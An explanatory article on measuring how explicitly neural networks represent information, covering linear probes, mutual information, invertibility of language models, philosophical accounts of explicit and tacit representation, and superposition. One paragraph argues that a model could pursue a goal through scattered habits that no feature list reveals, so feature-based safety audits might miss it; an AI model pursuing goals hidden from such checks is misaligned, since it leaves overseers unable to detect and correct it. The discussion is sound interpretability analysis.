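# How explicitly neural networks represent information, and how to measure it

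## Information in a network's activations, and what it means to read it

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long series of arithmetic steps. The intermediate results are lists of numbers, and any information the network has computed about its input has to be read from them. The same fact can be encoded in these lists in very different forms. Recovering it may take only a single weighted sum, or about as much computation as solving the original problem.

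This difference is called explicitness. Content is more explicit when a reader has to do less work to recover it. A "reader" is anything that computes the content from the network's activations: a statistical model that a researcher trains for the purpose, the network's own later steps, or a language model reporting the content when asked. Philosophers have their own criteria for when information counts as explicit, but the engineering problem arises even while those criteria are unsettled.

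### Layers, activations and probes

The network does its arithmetic in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the previous layer and combines them, using weights fixed during training, to produce a new list. The list a layer produces for a given input is called an activation. Each new photograph produces new activations from the same weights.

Most current language models use a design called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running list of numbers for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running list the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a fixed list that the model has for every token in its vocabulary. Each layer then takes weighted sums of the stream, computes something from them, and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and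 colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write the stream after layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_0 + the sum, over layers 1 to ℓ, of (attention output + MLP output)

where h_0 is the embedding, attention is the part of a layer that moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is the part that works on each position separately. Because layers add and do not overwrite, whatever one of them writes stays in the stream until a later one cancels it. The list is hundreds of numbers long in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and it can carry a good deal that no later layer has any use for.

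Most of the information in an activation is irrelevant to any particular task. A photograph of the savannah, for example, consists of a great many pixel values. If the task is to tell whether there is a lion in it, the task-relevant content is a single yes-or-no answer, and details such as the colour of the grass don't matter. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) print such a photograph next to a hex dump of it, which is the raw data written out as digits and letters. They say the hex dump holds more information than the picture, but only the picture helps a person who has to decide quickly whether to run.

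The same paper proposes an instrument for finding task-relevant content inside a network. A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict some property of the input from the activations at one layer, while the network itself stays frozen. Alain and Bengio use the simplest useful kind,

softmax(W h + b)

Here h is the activation, W and b are the numbers the probe learns, and W h + b gives one weighted sum for each possible label. The softmax function turns those sums into probabilities. Such probes have been compared to thermometers placed at many points in a machine.

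In their main experiment, they put probes along ResNet-50, an image classifier, and trained each one to predict the category of the photograph. The error rate was 99% at the input, 76% around the middle of the network and 31% at the last block. To keep the probes small, they averaged each channel over the whole picture. If they did that at the input too, the probe there had only three average colours to work with, which could help explain its high error. The fall within the network is harder to attribute to probe size, because the error dropped at every step, from 77% to 51%, across six successive blocks with activations of identical size.

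### Measuring information

Later layers contain no more information about the category than earlier ones, by information theory's exact definition of information.

Start with entropy, written H(T), which is the uncertainty about a property T in bits. If half of all savannah photographs contain a lion, then "lion or no lion" has an entropy of one bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin. Write H(T | R) for the uncertainty about T that remains, on average, once someone has seen the activation R. The mutual information between them is the difference:

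I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

In words, it measures how much seeing R reduces uncertainty about T. An activation that settles the lion question carries one bit about it, and an activation unrelated to lions carries zero.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, estimated the mutual information between a word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on) and its activation in BERT, a language model from Google. In their English data, part of speech had an entropy of 3.61 bits. When a probe used the activation to predict the part of speech, 0.23 bits of uncertainty remained, so the mutual information is at least about 3.38 bits. A probe's mistakes can only make the remaining uncertainty look larger than it is, so a better probe might lower the 0.23. The researchers therefore recommend using the strongest probe available to estimate mutual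 information.

The definition does not limit how much computation may be needed to predict T from R. H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal observer who knows the true probability of every label given every activation, however long those probabilities would take to compute.

### More processing, no more information

A network layer is deterministic: the same input always gives the same activation. Suppose S is the input sentence and R is an activation computed from S and nothing else. The data processing inequality then states that, for any property T of the sentence,

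I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

This is because anyone who has S can run the network to get R, so they cannot learn anything from R that they could not already work out from S. As Alain and Bengio write, "New information is never added as we propagate forward in a model."

If the computation is also invertible, meaning that different inputs always produce different activations, the inequality becomes an equality, because S can in principle be recovered from R and the same argument then applies in reverse. Pimentel and colleagues used this to prove that BERT's activations for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its syntax as the sentence does. They concluded that looking for syntax in activations makes no sense under that definition of information, since the answer is known in advance. They suggested that researchers pursue "ease of extraction" instead, but did not try to define it.

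Their proof assumed that no two sentences share an activation. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in decoder-only transformers, which generate text by predicting the next token, different prompts almost surely lead to different activations at the last token. The distance between two prompts' activations is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the model's weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. It is not zero everywhere, because for any two different prompts one can construct weights that give them different activations. Random starting weights therefore fall outside the zero-volume set with probability one, and gradient descent, the usual training procedure, does not move them into it.

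They also looked for exceptions and found none in about five billion comparisons between pairs of real prompts. Then they inverted activations from GPT-2 Small, using an algorithm that goes through the text one position at a time, trying candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed activation. It recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order also worked, but took more than an hour.

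The theorem does not cover rounding, although the search for collisions found none in models with coarsely rounded weights either. The algorithm needs the activations at every position. Recovering a prompt from the last position alone is possible in principle, but there is no efficient method yet. Invertibility also holds only for inputs that are actual token sequences. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that a transformer's components do send different inputs to the same output when the inputs can be arbitrary numbers. The result also doesn't apply to image classifiers like ResNet-50, which may well discard detail from layer to layer. If they do, the probe results are even stranger, because the later layers give a better answer while holding less information than the earlier ones.

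So the amount of information cannot explain why a late layer's representation is better than the raw input. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as one case of a wider paradox. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned superhuman play from the rules of the game and a short training algorithm, yet by classical measures of information it learned almost nothing. The paper avoids the paradox by limiting the observer's computing power. The amount of information in an object then depends on the observer, and computation can create information for an observer who could not have done that computation alone.

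Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) make the same point in *Conditional probing* with an encrypted document. The encrypted version has the same mutual information with the document's topic as the plain version, because mutual information is defined without any limit on the computation used to recover the topic, even if that includes breaking the code. Giving every possible sentence its own serial number would likewise preserve all the information about its grammar, but nobody would call the serial number a good representation of grammar. They describe a good representation as one that has already done useful "work" for whoever reads it.

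Measurements by Pimentel and colleagues show a small example of this. If every activation is unique, a word's activation in BERT determines which word it is, so it cannot carry less information about part of speech than the word alone does. Yet in six of their eleven languages, the probes did slightly worse with BERT than with fastText, a method that assigns each word one fixed list of numbers regardless of context. In Turkish, the remaining uncertainty about part of speech was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. The true uncertainty cannot be higher with BERT. The measured uncertainty was higher because the probes had limited training data and the fastText representations were easier to learn from.

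### Exclusive-or, worked in full

The smallest example uses two bits, x1 and x2, each set to 0 or 1 by a separate fair coin flip. Their exclusive-or is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

| x1 | x2 | Exclusive-or | x1 × x2 | x1 + x2 − 2(x1 × x2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose an activation consists of the pair (x1, x2). The exclusive-or has an entropy of one bit, and the pair determines it completely, so the mutual information is one bit, the most it could be. (Either coin alone gives zero bits, since the other is still a fair flip.)

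A linear reader computes w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b for some fixed weights and answers 1 if the result is above zero. This is the same as drawing a straight line in the plane and answering 1 on one side of it. To be right on (0, 1) and (1, 0), the reader needs w2 + b and w1 + b both above zero, so their sum, w1 + w2 + 2b, must be above zero. To be right on (0, 0) and (1, 1), it needs b and w1 + w2 + b both at or below zero, so their sum, which is also w1 + w2 + 2b, must be at or below zero. No choice of weights meets both conditions, so every linear reader gets at least one of the four cases wrong. The highest possible accuracy is therefore 75%, which a linear reader reaches by answering 1 whenever x1 + x2 is more than one half.

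A linear probe trained in the usual way on this pair of bits would do no better than chance, even though the best linear rule scores 75%. The standard training penalty is heaviest for confident mistakes, and on these four cases it is lowest when the probe gives both answers a probability of one half every time.

We can next add the product of the two bits to the activation as a third number. *Linear separability and feature design*, from Fleuret's deep learning course, uses this standard construction. A linear rule can now compute x1 + x2 − 2(x1 × x2), which equals the exclusive-or, as the last column of the table shows, so accuracy rises to 100%. The mutual information is still one bit, because the product is determined by the original two bits and deleting it gives them back. The only difference is that the activation now includes the product, so the reader no longer has to multiply the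 bits, which a linear rule cannot do. If (x1, x2) were one layer of a network and the three numbers were the next, the accuracy of linear probes would rise from one layer to the next with no change in information.

### Ease, reader and use

The exclusive-or example suggests measuring how accessible information is by counting the operations still needed to extract it, but nobody knows the minimum number for a real network. The number of layers in the probe is a poor substitute because, as Pimentel and colleagues note, a probe with one hidden layer can already represent any function over a bounded range of inputs if the layer is wide enough. A workable measure has to use something else, perhaps the complexity of the probe or the number of training examples it needs.

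Whether an activation represents information explicitly also depends on the reader. If the activation contains only the two bits, a linear rule can't compute their exclusive-or, but a probe with a small hidden layer can do the multiplication itself and score 100%. A claim that the activation represents the exclusive-or explicitly therefore needs to specify the reader. One approach, usable information, includes the choice of reader in its definition.

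A probe cannot show whether the network itself reads the content that the probe decodes. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with brain recordings. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues, 2016) argues that much of the field studies what an experimenter can decode from neural activity, when it should study what the rest of the brain can decode. The paper gives the example of a thermostat, where the current in the wire counts as information about temperature because the heater responds to it. If the heater responded only to the timing of pulses, a steady current would not be information for the system, even if an engineer could interpret it with a meter.

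The three-number activation can fail in this way if the next layer gives the product x1 × x2 a weight of zero. A linear probe still scores 100%, but the network's output would be the same without the product. Barez and colleagues warn that real models can contain such leftovers from earlier processing, and they advise against concluding from a probe alone that a model uses what the probe found. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change it inside the network and observe the effect on the output.

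## When information counts as explicit

Philosophers and cognitive scientists have debated what makes information explicit since at least the early 1980s, mostly with digital computers and brains in mind. Some define it by structure, so that information is explicit if an identifiable part of the system stands for it. Others define it by process, so that information is explicit if the system can access it quickly. The same information often meets one standard but not the other, and current methods for studying neural networks differ in which standard they rely on.

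### What a notation makes easy

*The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of Marr's (1982) book on vision, describes a representation as a formal system that makes certain kinds of information explicit, plus rules for applying the system. The standard examples are Arabic, binary and Roman numerals, which are three such systems for representing the same numbers.

| Number | Arabic | Binary | Roman |
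|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty-seven | 37 | 100101 | XXXVII |
| One thousand | 1000 | 1111101000 | M |
| One thousand and twenty-four | 1024 | 10000000000 | MXXIV |

The Arabic numeral 37 makes explicit that the number is three tens and seven ones, while the binary numeral for the same number, 100101, makes explicit that it is 32 + 4 + 1. In Arabic numerals, 1000 is easy to recognize as a power of ten because it is a one followed by zeros, but a reader has to halve 1024 ten times to find out whether it is a power of two. In binary, 1024 is a one followed by zeros, so the power of two is easy to recognize and the power of ten is harder. Marr concludes that any notation makes some information explicit at the expense of other information.

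The entries in each row determine the same number, so they have the same mutual information with any property of that number. It therefore makes little sense to call a notation explicit in general. Arabic numerals are explicit about powers of ten, and they make addition and multiplication easier than Roman numerals do.

Converting between notations also takes computation. Electronic circuits suit base two, but people enter and read numbers in base ten. Marr notes that general-purpose computers convert to binary, calculate and convert back, while most business computers and pocket calculators of the time calculated in decimal, using less efficient circuits. A network does a similar conversion when it computes x1 × x2 in one layer so that the next layer can find the exclusive-or with a weighted sum.

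Marr gives no way to measure how far a representation pushes information into the background. The usual notation leaves both the exclusive-or of two bits and the prime factors of a thousand-digit number in the background, but the prime factors take far more work to recover.

### The chess program and its queen

The philosopher Daniel Dennett divided representation into explicit, implicit and tacit. *Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005) quotes his definition of explicit representation, which requires a physically structured object, such as a string of symbols, in the functionally relevant place in the system. The object must have a meaning, and the system must have some mechanism for reading it, so a sentence stored where nothing ever reads it would not qualify.

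For Dennett, content is implicit if it follows logically from what is explicit. *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) gives the example of a system that explicitly represents "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears." The system implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if it never draws that conclusion. Like mutual information, this definition ignores how much computation it takes to derive the content. The axioms of geometry imply both easy theorems and theorems that take years to prove.

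Tacit representation covers abilities that are built into a system. Dennett's example is a pocket calculator. It explicitly represents the question, the answer and some interim results, but it does not look up a rule that 2 + 2 = 4. Engineers designed its circuits so that the answers conform to arithmetic.

Dennett also described a chess programmer who complained that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark helped predict the program's play, since an opponent could usually count on chasing its queen around the board. But the program contained no statement to that effect. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes several ways this could happen.

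The least interesting possibility is that the program constructs the goal while it runs. It might have a rule to deploy its highest-rated piece in certain circumstances, which might happen to arise early in the game. The goal would then be explicit even though the programmer never wrote it down, so Cummins sets this case aside.

More interestingly, the tendency may come from the order in which the program considers its pieces. Suppose it considers its lowest-rated pieces first, and the queen only if no other piece has an acceptable move. Suppose also that it scores moves for aggression, which suits the middle and end of the game. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the program rejects the other pieces' moves and reaches the queen much too soon.

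The tendency could also depend on the opponents. If the program has weak tactics for controlling the centre of the board, good players may respond in ways that leave its queen as the only piece able to protect its knights. Cummins compares this to directions to a house that list only turns and landmarks. They lead to a definite address if someone follows them in the right streets, but nobody could work out the address from the directions alone.

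Cummins argues that a program can contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen" without representing that rule to itself. It may just execute the rule, as a rubber band executes the rule "if pulled, stretch". The program would know or believe the rule only if a representation of it existed in the system while it runs, was available as a premise in reasoning, and could be revised in light of evidence. Cummins still thinks the inexplicit information is real and helps explain how the program plays.

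A probe predicts a property that varies from one input to the next, so it can't detect a disposition that a program always has. If a chess program is disposed to bring its queen out early in every game, the label "has this disposition" is the same for every board position. The label therefore has zero entropy and zero mutual information with any activation. To find the disposition, a researcher would have to compare different programs or trace what this one does step by step.

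Some critics doubt that tacit representation is representation at all. A calculator circuit conforms to the laws of arithmetic, but a paper aeroplane conforms to the laws of aerodynamics and nobody thinks it represents them. Spitzer answers with the philosopher Fred Dretske's test, under which a state represents something if it carries information about it and has the function of doing so. Calculator circuits meet this test because engineers designed them to do arithmetic. The answer works less well for the chess program, whose early queen moves were accidental and served no function.

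### Structure against speed

Classical cognitive science, which treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols, usually applied the structural standard. According to Steiner, the philosopher Jerry Fodor held that a system represents content explicitly when the form of a symbol encodes it, and that a thought can cause behaviour only if its content is explicit in this sense. Rules were an exception, because a system that had to consult an explicit rule before applying any rule could never start. At least some rules must therefore be built into the machinery.

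Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, argued that ordinary intuitions about explicitness are confused and inconsistent, and that they rely too heavily on written language. A word on a page has a definite location and a definite meaning, it keeps that meaning when moved, and anyone who knows the language can understand it immediately. Kirsh doubted that mental representations have all these properties.

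These criteria can conflict because location, movability and determinate meaning are matters of structure, while access is a matter of process. The sentence "Police police police police police" is grammatical and means that police whom other police police themselves police police. Every word is visible, but most people need considerable effort to work out the meaning. The sentence therefore seems perfectly explicit by the structural criteria, but does poorly by the standard of quick access. Conversely, knowledge spread across the weights of a neural network has no neat location, but the network can use it at once.

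Kirsh came down mostly on the side of process, writing that explicitness "really concerns how quickly information can be accessed". In place of the four properties of words, Kirsh proposed conditions on use:

- The system can easily separate one symbol from another.
- Identifying a symbol and its meaning is trivial.
- The system can read the symbol in constant time, and the symbol fits within the reader's span of attention.
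- What the symbol explicitly encodes depends on the processes that it sets off in constant time.

An operation takes constant time if the number of steps stays the same however large the problem gets. Consider the exclusive-or of a long row of bits, which is 1 if the row has an odd number of ones. A machine that combines two bits per step needs 1,023 steps for a row of 1,024 bits, and about twice as many for a row twice as long. If the answer is already stored in an extra bit at a known position, reading it takes one step for a row of any length. By the constant-time test, the answer is explicit only when that extra bit is present.

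How much computation it takes to extract information depends on the reader. A machine that can combine many pairs of bits at once needs only ten rounds for the same 1,024 bits. Kirsh therefore treated explicitness as a matter of degree that is relative to the reader: the more computation a reader must do to extract some content, the less explicit that content is for that reader. "The fifth root of 3125" is a less explicit way to write 5 than the numeral, and "the seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125" is less explicit still. Someone who has memorised the powers of five, though, may simply recall both answers.

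Taken literally, the constant-time test is not much help with neural networks, because every probe of fixed size runs in constant time. An activation has a fixed length, so such a probe performs the same number of operations on every activation, whether it computes one weighted sum or has a million hidden units. Distinguishing between these probes requires the graded version of the test, which measures how much computation each probe does.

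Other philosophers found the test too strict even for everyday cases. The time it takes to understand a sentence depends on its length and complexity, so almost no natural-language sentence would pass, yet a plain printed sentence is one of the clearest examples of explicit representation. These critics also denied that ordinary usage was seriously confused. They offered definitions that preserve both the straightforward uses of "explicit" and "implicit" and the long dispute over whether human minds represent beliefs and rules explicitly, as classical theorists thought, or implicitly, as supporters of neural-network models did.

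The objection about sentences is strong against a yes-or-no test of explicitness but weaker against the idea that explicitness comes in degrees, since a sentence can be highly explicit without being perfectly so. An intermediate proposal in the philosophical literature combines the two standards. Information must meet a structural requirement to be explicit, but it can then be explicit to different degrees. Supporters argue that this proposal fits psychological research better than its rivals do. It also fits the usual practice in work on networks, where researchers pick out a particular activation and then measure how hard it is to read the content from it.

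### Should access matter at all?

Steiner objects to defining explicitness by access. Parts of the visual system process information that a person can never report or use for other purposes, but this information has a distinct physical form and affects behaviour. It would not count as explicit if explicitness required wide access. Steiner also distinguishes information that a system could access from information that is currently active in it. Long-term knowledge stored in connection weights may be easy to retrieve, but that does not make it explicit before the system retrieves it.

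Steiner defines a content as explicit at a given time if a distinct physical structure occurs then and has the function of carrying that content. The same neurons can take part in several structures at once, as long as no two contents share exactly the same active parts.

In artificial networks, this definition would exclude most of what the weights store, because each weight contributes to many contents at once. Two contents in an activation could both be explicit if they share only some of its numbers, but not if each is spread across all of them. The definition is binary, so it cannot rank content that a weighted sum can recover above content that requires a hidden layer to recover. It also requires evidence of function, which a probe does not provide.

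The philosopher Andy Clark, whom Steiner criticises, ties explicitness to use more closely than Kirsh does. For Clark, explicitness depends on both how easily a system can use the information and how many different uses it can make of it. Speed alone doesn't capture the second dimension, because a reflex may use a piece of information very quickly even though no other process can ever use it.

### Degrees of being a representation

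All these criteria concern how explicitly a system represents something, assuming that it does. Whether something is a representation at all may also be a matter of degree, according to an argument from work on predictive processing, a theory in which the brain continually predicts its sensory input and learns from its errors. The argument concerns two features that many philosophers expect representations to have, structural similarity and decoupling.

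A map is structurally similar to a town if the spatial relations between its points match those between the buildings. The match counts only if the user can exploit it. For example, a walker who cannot read contour lines gets no information about height from them. This restriction is needed because an observer who is free to invent mappings can find some match between almost any two complex systems. Flexible probes raise the same worry, since they can map activations to almost any set of labels. Similarity is a matter of degree, because one map can preserve more usable relations than another, or preserve them in finer detail.

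Decoupling is independence from current stimulation. Rats that have learned a roundabout route to a goal will switch to a more direct one when an experimenter blocks the familiar path, which suggests that they have some map-like knowledge that does not depend on what they currently see. To see how this can be partial, suppose a system estimates some quantity by mixing what it senses with what it expected:

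estimate = w × (sensed value) + (1 − w) × (expected value)

The estimate follows the senses completely when w = 1 and ignores them when w = 0, which is full decoupling. Values in between give partial decoupling. In predictive processing, the brain adjusts a weight like this according to how reliable it expects the incoming signal to be.

If these features make a state a representation, and they come in degrees, then being a representation may also come in degrees. That conclusion is disputable, because a theorist could set a minimum for each feature and call everything above it a representation, just as examiners turn marks into passes and fails. The argument also assumes that representations exist, which some philosophers of mind deny. The degree to which a state is a representation is also separate from how explicit its information is, since a detailed, fully decoupled map could still be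 slow and hard to read.

### Networks that compute without a feature

Many neural network researchers look for features, which are identifiable patterns in the activations that each stand for something. According to the strongest form of the linear representation hypothesis, all the content a network works with is encoded as directions in its activations. Some interpretability researchers doubt this, and they use Dennett's notion of tacit representation to explain why.

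Suppose a chess-playing network explicitly represents the board. It still has to choose a move, which is about as hard to do from the internal board as from the real one. Adding another explicit representation would only postpone the problem. At some point the network needs machinery that works without consulting another representation. For example, its knowledge of how knights move could consist of many small circuits that together produce legal knight moves, with no activation that represents the rule.

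Finding a feature may show how a network represents information without showing how the network computed it. For example, if one direction in a language model is active whenever the text is in Arabic, researchers know how the model represents this fact. They do not yet know whether the model detects Arabic letters or uses a more sophisticated process that responds to grammar.

AlphaZero, the game-playing program, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The network produces an explicit estimate of how good a position is. But if the program chooses a move because of what a long search found, the reasons for the choice may exist only in the search as a whole. This is a clear example of tacit computation, though it is weaker evidence about language models, which are not paired with a search procedure. The researchers who make this argument would be surprised to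 find a literal tree search in a language model's weights.

The argument applies to one proposal for making AI safe, which is to list all of a model's features and check whether any is dangerous. Bacteria behave in ways that help them reproduce, without representing reproduction as a goal. If a model pursued a goal through a similar collection of separate habits, even a complete list of its features might have no entry for that goal. Finding a feature can be good evidence of explicit content, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the corresponding ability.

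### The criterion behind each measurement

The main methods for studying content in networks each take one or more of these criteria for granted.

| Method | What the content must satisfy | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A weighted sum recovers it | Process, for a very limited reader |
| Search for single-content directions | An identifiable direction stands for it | Structure |
| Probe adjusted for complexity | Less learning or computation by the reader means more explicit content | Process, in degrees |
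| Removal experiment | Deleting part of the activation removes it and changes behaviour | Structure and function |
| Swapping experiment | Replacing part of the activation changes behaviour as the new content would predict | Structure and function |
| Report and reuse | The model can state it and apply it to new tasks | Process, including variety of use |

Report and reuse come closest to Cummins's condition for belief, which is that the content be available as a premise in reasoning. Removal and swapping experiments test whether the network depends on the content, and content can pass them without being easy to read. In the exclusive-or example, suppose the activation holds only the two bits and the later layers compute their exclusive-or correctly. Replacing the pair (0, 0) with (0, 1) changes the network's answer from 0 to 1, so the network depends on the pair, but a linear probe cannot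 recover the exclusive-or from the activation.

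## Linear probes and the forms in which content is stored

The linear probe is the most common test of whether content is explicit in a network. By this test, content is explicit if a weighted sum of the network's activations alone can recover it. Networks also use codes that no weighted sum can decode, and a probe can fail because the researcher looked for the wrong property.

### Training a probe

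Suppose a researcher wants to find out where a language model makes explicit whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect several thousand sentences, label each subject as singular or plural, run the sentences through the frozen model and save the activation h at one layer.
2. Use most of the sentences to fit W and b in softmax(Wh + b). Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log(the probability the probe gives to the correct label).
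3. Measure the probe's accuracy on the remaining sentences.
4. Repeat with a new probe at every other layer, and compare the accuracies.

If h has 4,000 numbers, the probe learns 4,000 weights and one constant for each of the two labels, or 8,002 numbers in total. The cross-entropy of a linear probe is convex, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Bad luck in training is therefore unlikely to explain why a probe does worse at one layer than at another. Probes with several layers lose this convexity, which is one reason Alain and Bengio thought it premature to use them.

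The third step is necessary because a probe with enough weights can memorise its training examples. The early layers of Inception v3, an image classifier, produce up to a few million numbers per picture, and a single probe on them would take up gigabytes. Alain and Bengio kept 1,000 randomly chosen numbers from each layer. That was a quarter of the smallest layer but only about 0.2% of one with 426,320 numbers, and they found no simple way to compare the layers fairly.

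Probes can reveal problems that don't show in a network's output. Alain and Bengio built a network of 128 layers, too deep to train normally, and added a shortcut around the first half. The network then learned to classify handwritten digits, but probes showed that the bypassed half carried no useful signal, even though its weights were not zero.

They also probed a small digit classifier before training, when its weights were still random, and the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers. Most of the improvement came at the first ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A random weighted sum followed by a ReLU gives the probe a new non-linear combination of the inputs, much as adding x1 × x2 did in the exclusive-or example. High probe accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the network learned anything, so experimenters need controls such as an untrained copy of the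 network.

### Why weighted sums became the standard

The idea of judging a representation by what a linear reader can do with it was already common in visual neuroscience. *Untangling invariant object recognition* (DiCarlo and Cox, 2007) described recognition as a problem of format. Each view of a man, Joe, produces a pattern of activity across the cells of the eye. The patterns from all possible views of him, from every angle and in every kind of light, form a curved surface in a space with one axis per cell. Views of another man, Sam, form a second surface. In the eye, the two surfaces are so tangled that no flat boundary can separate them. If later stages of the visual system untangle them, a flat boundary is enough to tell Joe from Sam.

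DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, reviewed evidence that the brain recognizes objects through a rapid series of mostly feedforward steps, ending in the inferior temporal cortex. Linear classifiers trained on recordings from this area can often identify the category of an object despite changes in its position, size and background.

A neuron could also plausibly implement a flat boundary, by adding up its inputs with fixed weights and firing when the total passes a threshold. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* uses such a boundary as its model of a simple, biologically plausible readout. The argument is stronger for artificial networks, because most of their layers begin by taking weighted sums. An image classifier's last step is softmax(Wh + b), so training directly pushes the last layer to make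 the categories linearly separable. Alain and Bengio regarded separability in earlier layers as a by-product, and were surprised by how steadily it increased with depth.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They assume that pictures arise from underlying factors, such as whether an elephant is present. They argue that if a network's training reaches the best possible solution and its activations preserve all these factors, the activations must be linearly related to the factors. To illustrate this, they added a vision model's activation for a picture of an elephant to its activation for a picture of a pink ball. The sum was close to the activation for a picture of both. The same held for photographs of a dog and a cat, and ten further examples showed the effect in the activations but not in the pixels. These results are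 suggestive, but the sample is small and real training rarely meets the theorem's ideal conditions.

Brain research also shows why a linear decoder's success can be misleading. *Neuronal tuning and population representations of shape and category* describes recordings from human visual cortex in which the experimenters varied the shape and category of objects separately. The neurons responded mainly to shape, yet linear decoders could reliably classify category, even from entirely shape-based data sets. A decoder can presumably infer category from many small differences in shape, without any part of the representation being organised by category.

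Decoding accuracy can even mislead researchers about which brain area represents colour as people perceive it. *Representational geometry* discusses a brain-imaging study in which decoders identified colours most accurately from V1, the first visual area of the cortex. But V4, a later area, was the only one where the similarities between responses matched the similarities people see between colours.

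A representation that makes objects easy to recognise can also keep other information accessible. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* found that stimulus orientation could be decoded in macaques from the earliest visual areas through to the inferior temporal cortex, though with varying accuracy. The information was also arranged differently from area to area, so it may serve different purposes at different stages.

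A linear probe can extract only some of the information that the next layer of a network can use. An MLP in a transformer takes weighted sums, applies a non-linear function and takes weighted sums again. This is enough to compute exclusive-or, which a linear probe cannot do. Linear probing is therefore a strict test of explicitness, and content that fails it may still be easy for the network to use.

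### The linear representation hypothesis

Research on language models has turned this preference for linear readers into a hypothesis about how networks store content. The linear representation hypothesis treats an activation as a sum of directions:

h = z1·a1 + z2·a2 + … + zm·am

Each a is a direction that stands for one feature, such as "this text is about dogs", and each z is how strongly that feature is present. The weak form is that networks encode some concepts this way, and the strong form is that they encode all concepts this way. Much evidence supports the weak form. The strong form is much harder to support, because finding linear features, however many, doesn't rule out concepts that are encoded differently.

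An activation that is just the sum of one direction per concept does not record the order of the concepts. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) gives the example of the sequence 2, 1, 7, which has the same sum as 2, 7, 1. The network could instead have a separate direction for every pair of number and position, but in language this would require one for every combination of word and grammatical role. Separate directions also would not capture what "chef" as a subject has in common with "chef" as an object.

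Zhang and McCoy instead use tensor products, a method from earlier work on representing symbols in networks. Each number has a vector f and each position has a vector r. Multiplying every entry of f by every entry of r gives a grid of numbers, and the sequence is the sum of its grids:

f(2) ⊗ r(1st) + f(1) ⊗ r(2nd) + f(7) ⊗ r(3rd)

To find the second number, we can multiply this sum by a vector whose product with r(2nd) is 1 and whose product with the other position vectors is 0. The other terms vanish, leaving f(1). This operation is linear, so a linear probe can learn it.

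Zhang and McCoy tested the idea on small networks that copied or reversed sequences of six numbers. When they replaced each network's activation with an approximation of this form, the output was still correct 99.97% of the time on average. For simple sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", similar approximations explained more than 60% of the variation in activations from three large language models, including Qwen3-8B. Probes built directly from the approximations performed about as well as trained ones. The experiments used sequences and sentences with a fixed structure, and the researchers specified the roles in advance, so the approach is untested on ordinary text.

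### Linear storage without linear access

Even if a network stores every feature as a direction, linear probes may not be able to read them all. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish two claims that earlier work often treated as equivalent. Linear representation means that the activation h is a sum of feature directions, as in the formula above. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector b for which the weighted sum b·h is always within a small error ε of the feature's strength z.

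A feature's direction and its probe vector can differ. Suppose the direction for "cat" is (1, 0) and the direction for "happy" is (1, 1). The activation is then (z_cat + z_happy, z_happy). The probe vector (1, −1) recovers z_cat exactly by subtracting the second number from the first. However, adding (1, −1) to the activation would raise z_cat by two but also lower z_happy by one, so it is a poor way to make the text more about cats. Garg and colleagues prove that a feature's direction and its probe vector can be almost at right angles.

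When there are more features than neurons, which researchers call superposition, the features interfere with one another. The probe for feature i returns

b_i·h = z_i(b_i·a_i) + the sum, over other active features j, of z_j(b_i·a_j)

The second part is interference. If k features are active at once, their small contributions can all have the same sign and add up. One way to keep the total error below ε is to make each overlap b_i·a_j smaller than ε/k. Among m random directions in d dimensions, the largest overlap is roughly √(log m / d). Setting this equal to ε/k and solving for d shows that about k² log m / ε² neurons are enough.

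Garg and colleagues prove that no linear scheme can do much better. They compare this with a classical result about unrestricted readers, which can search all the combinations of feature strengths that would produce the observed activation and select the one with the smallest total size. If the directions are suitable, this recovers the features exactly with far fewer neurons.

| Reader | Number of neurons | With m = 1,000,000 and k = 10 |
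|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | k log(m/k) is enough | 115 |
| Linear | At least k² log(m/k) / log k | 500 |
| Linear | k² log m is enough | 1,382 |

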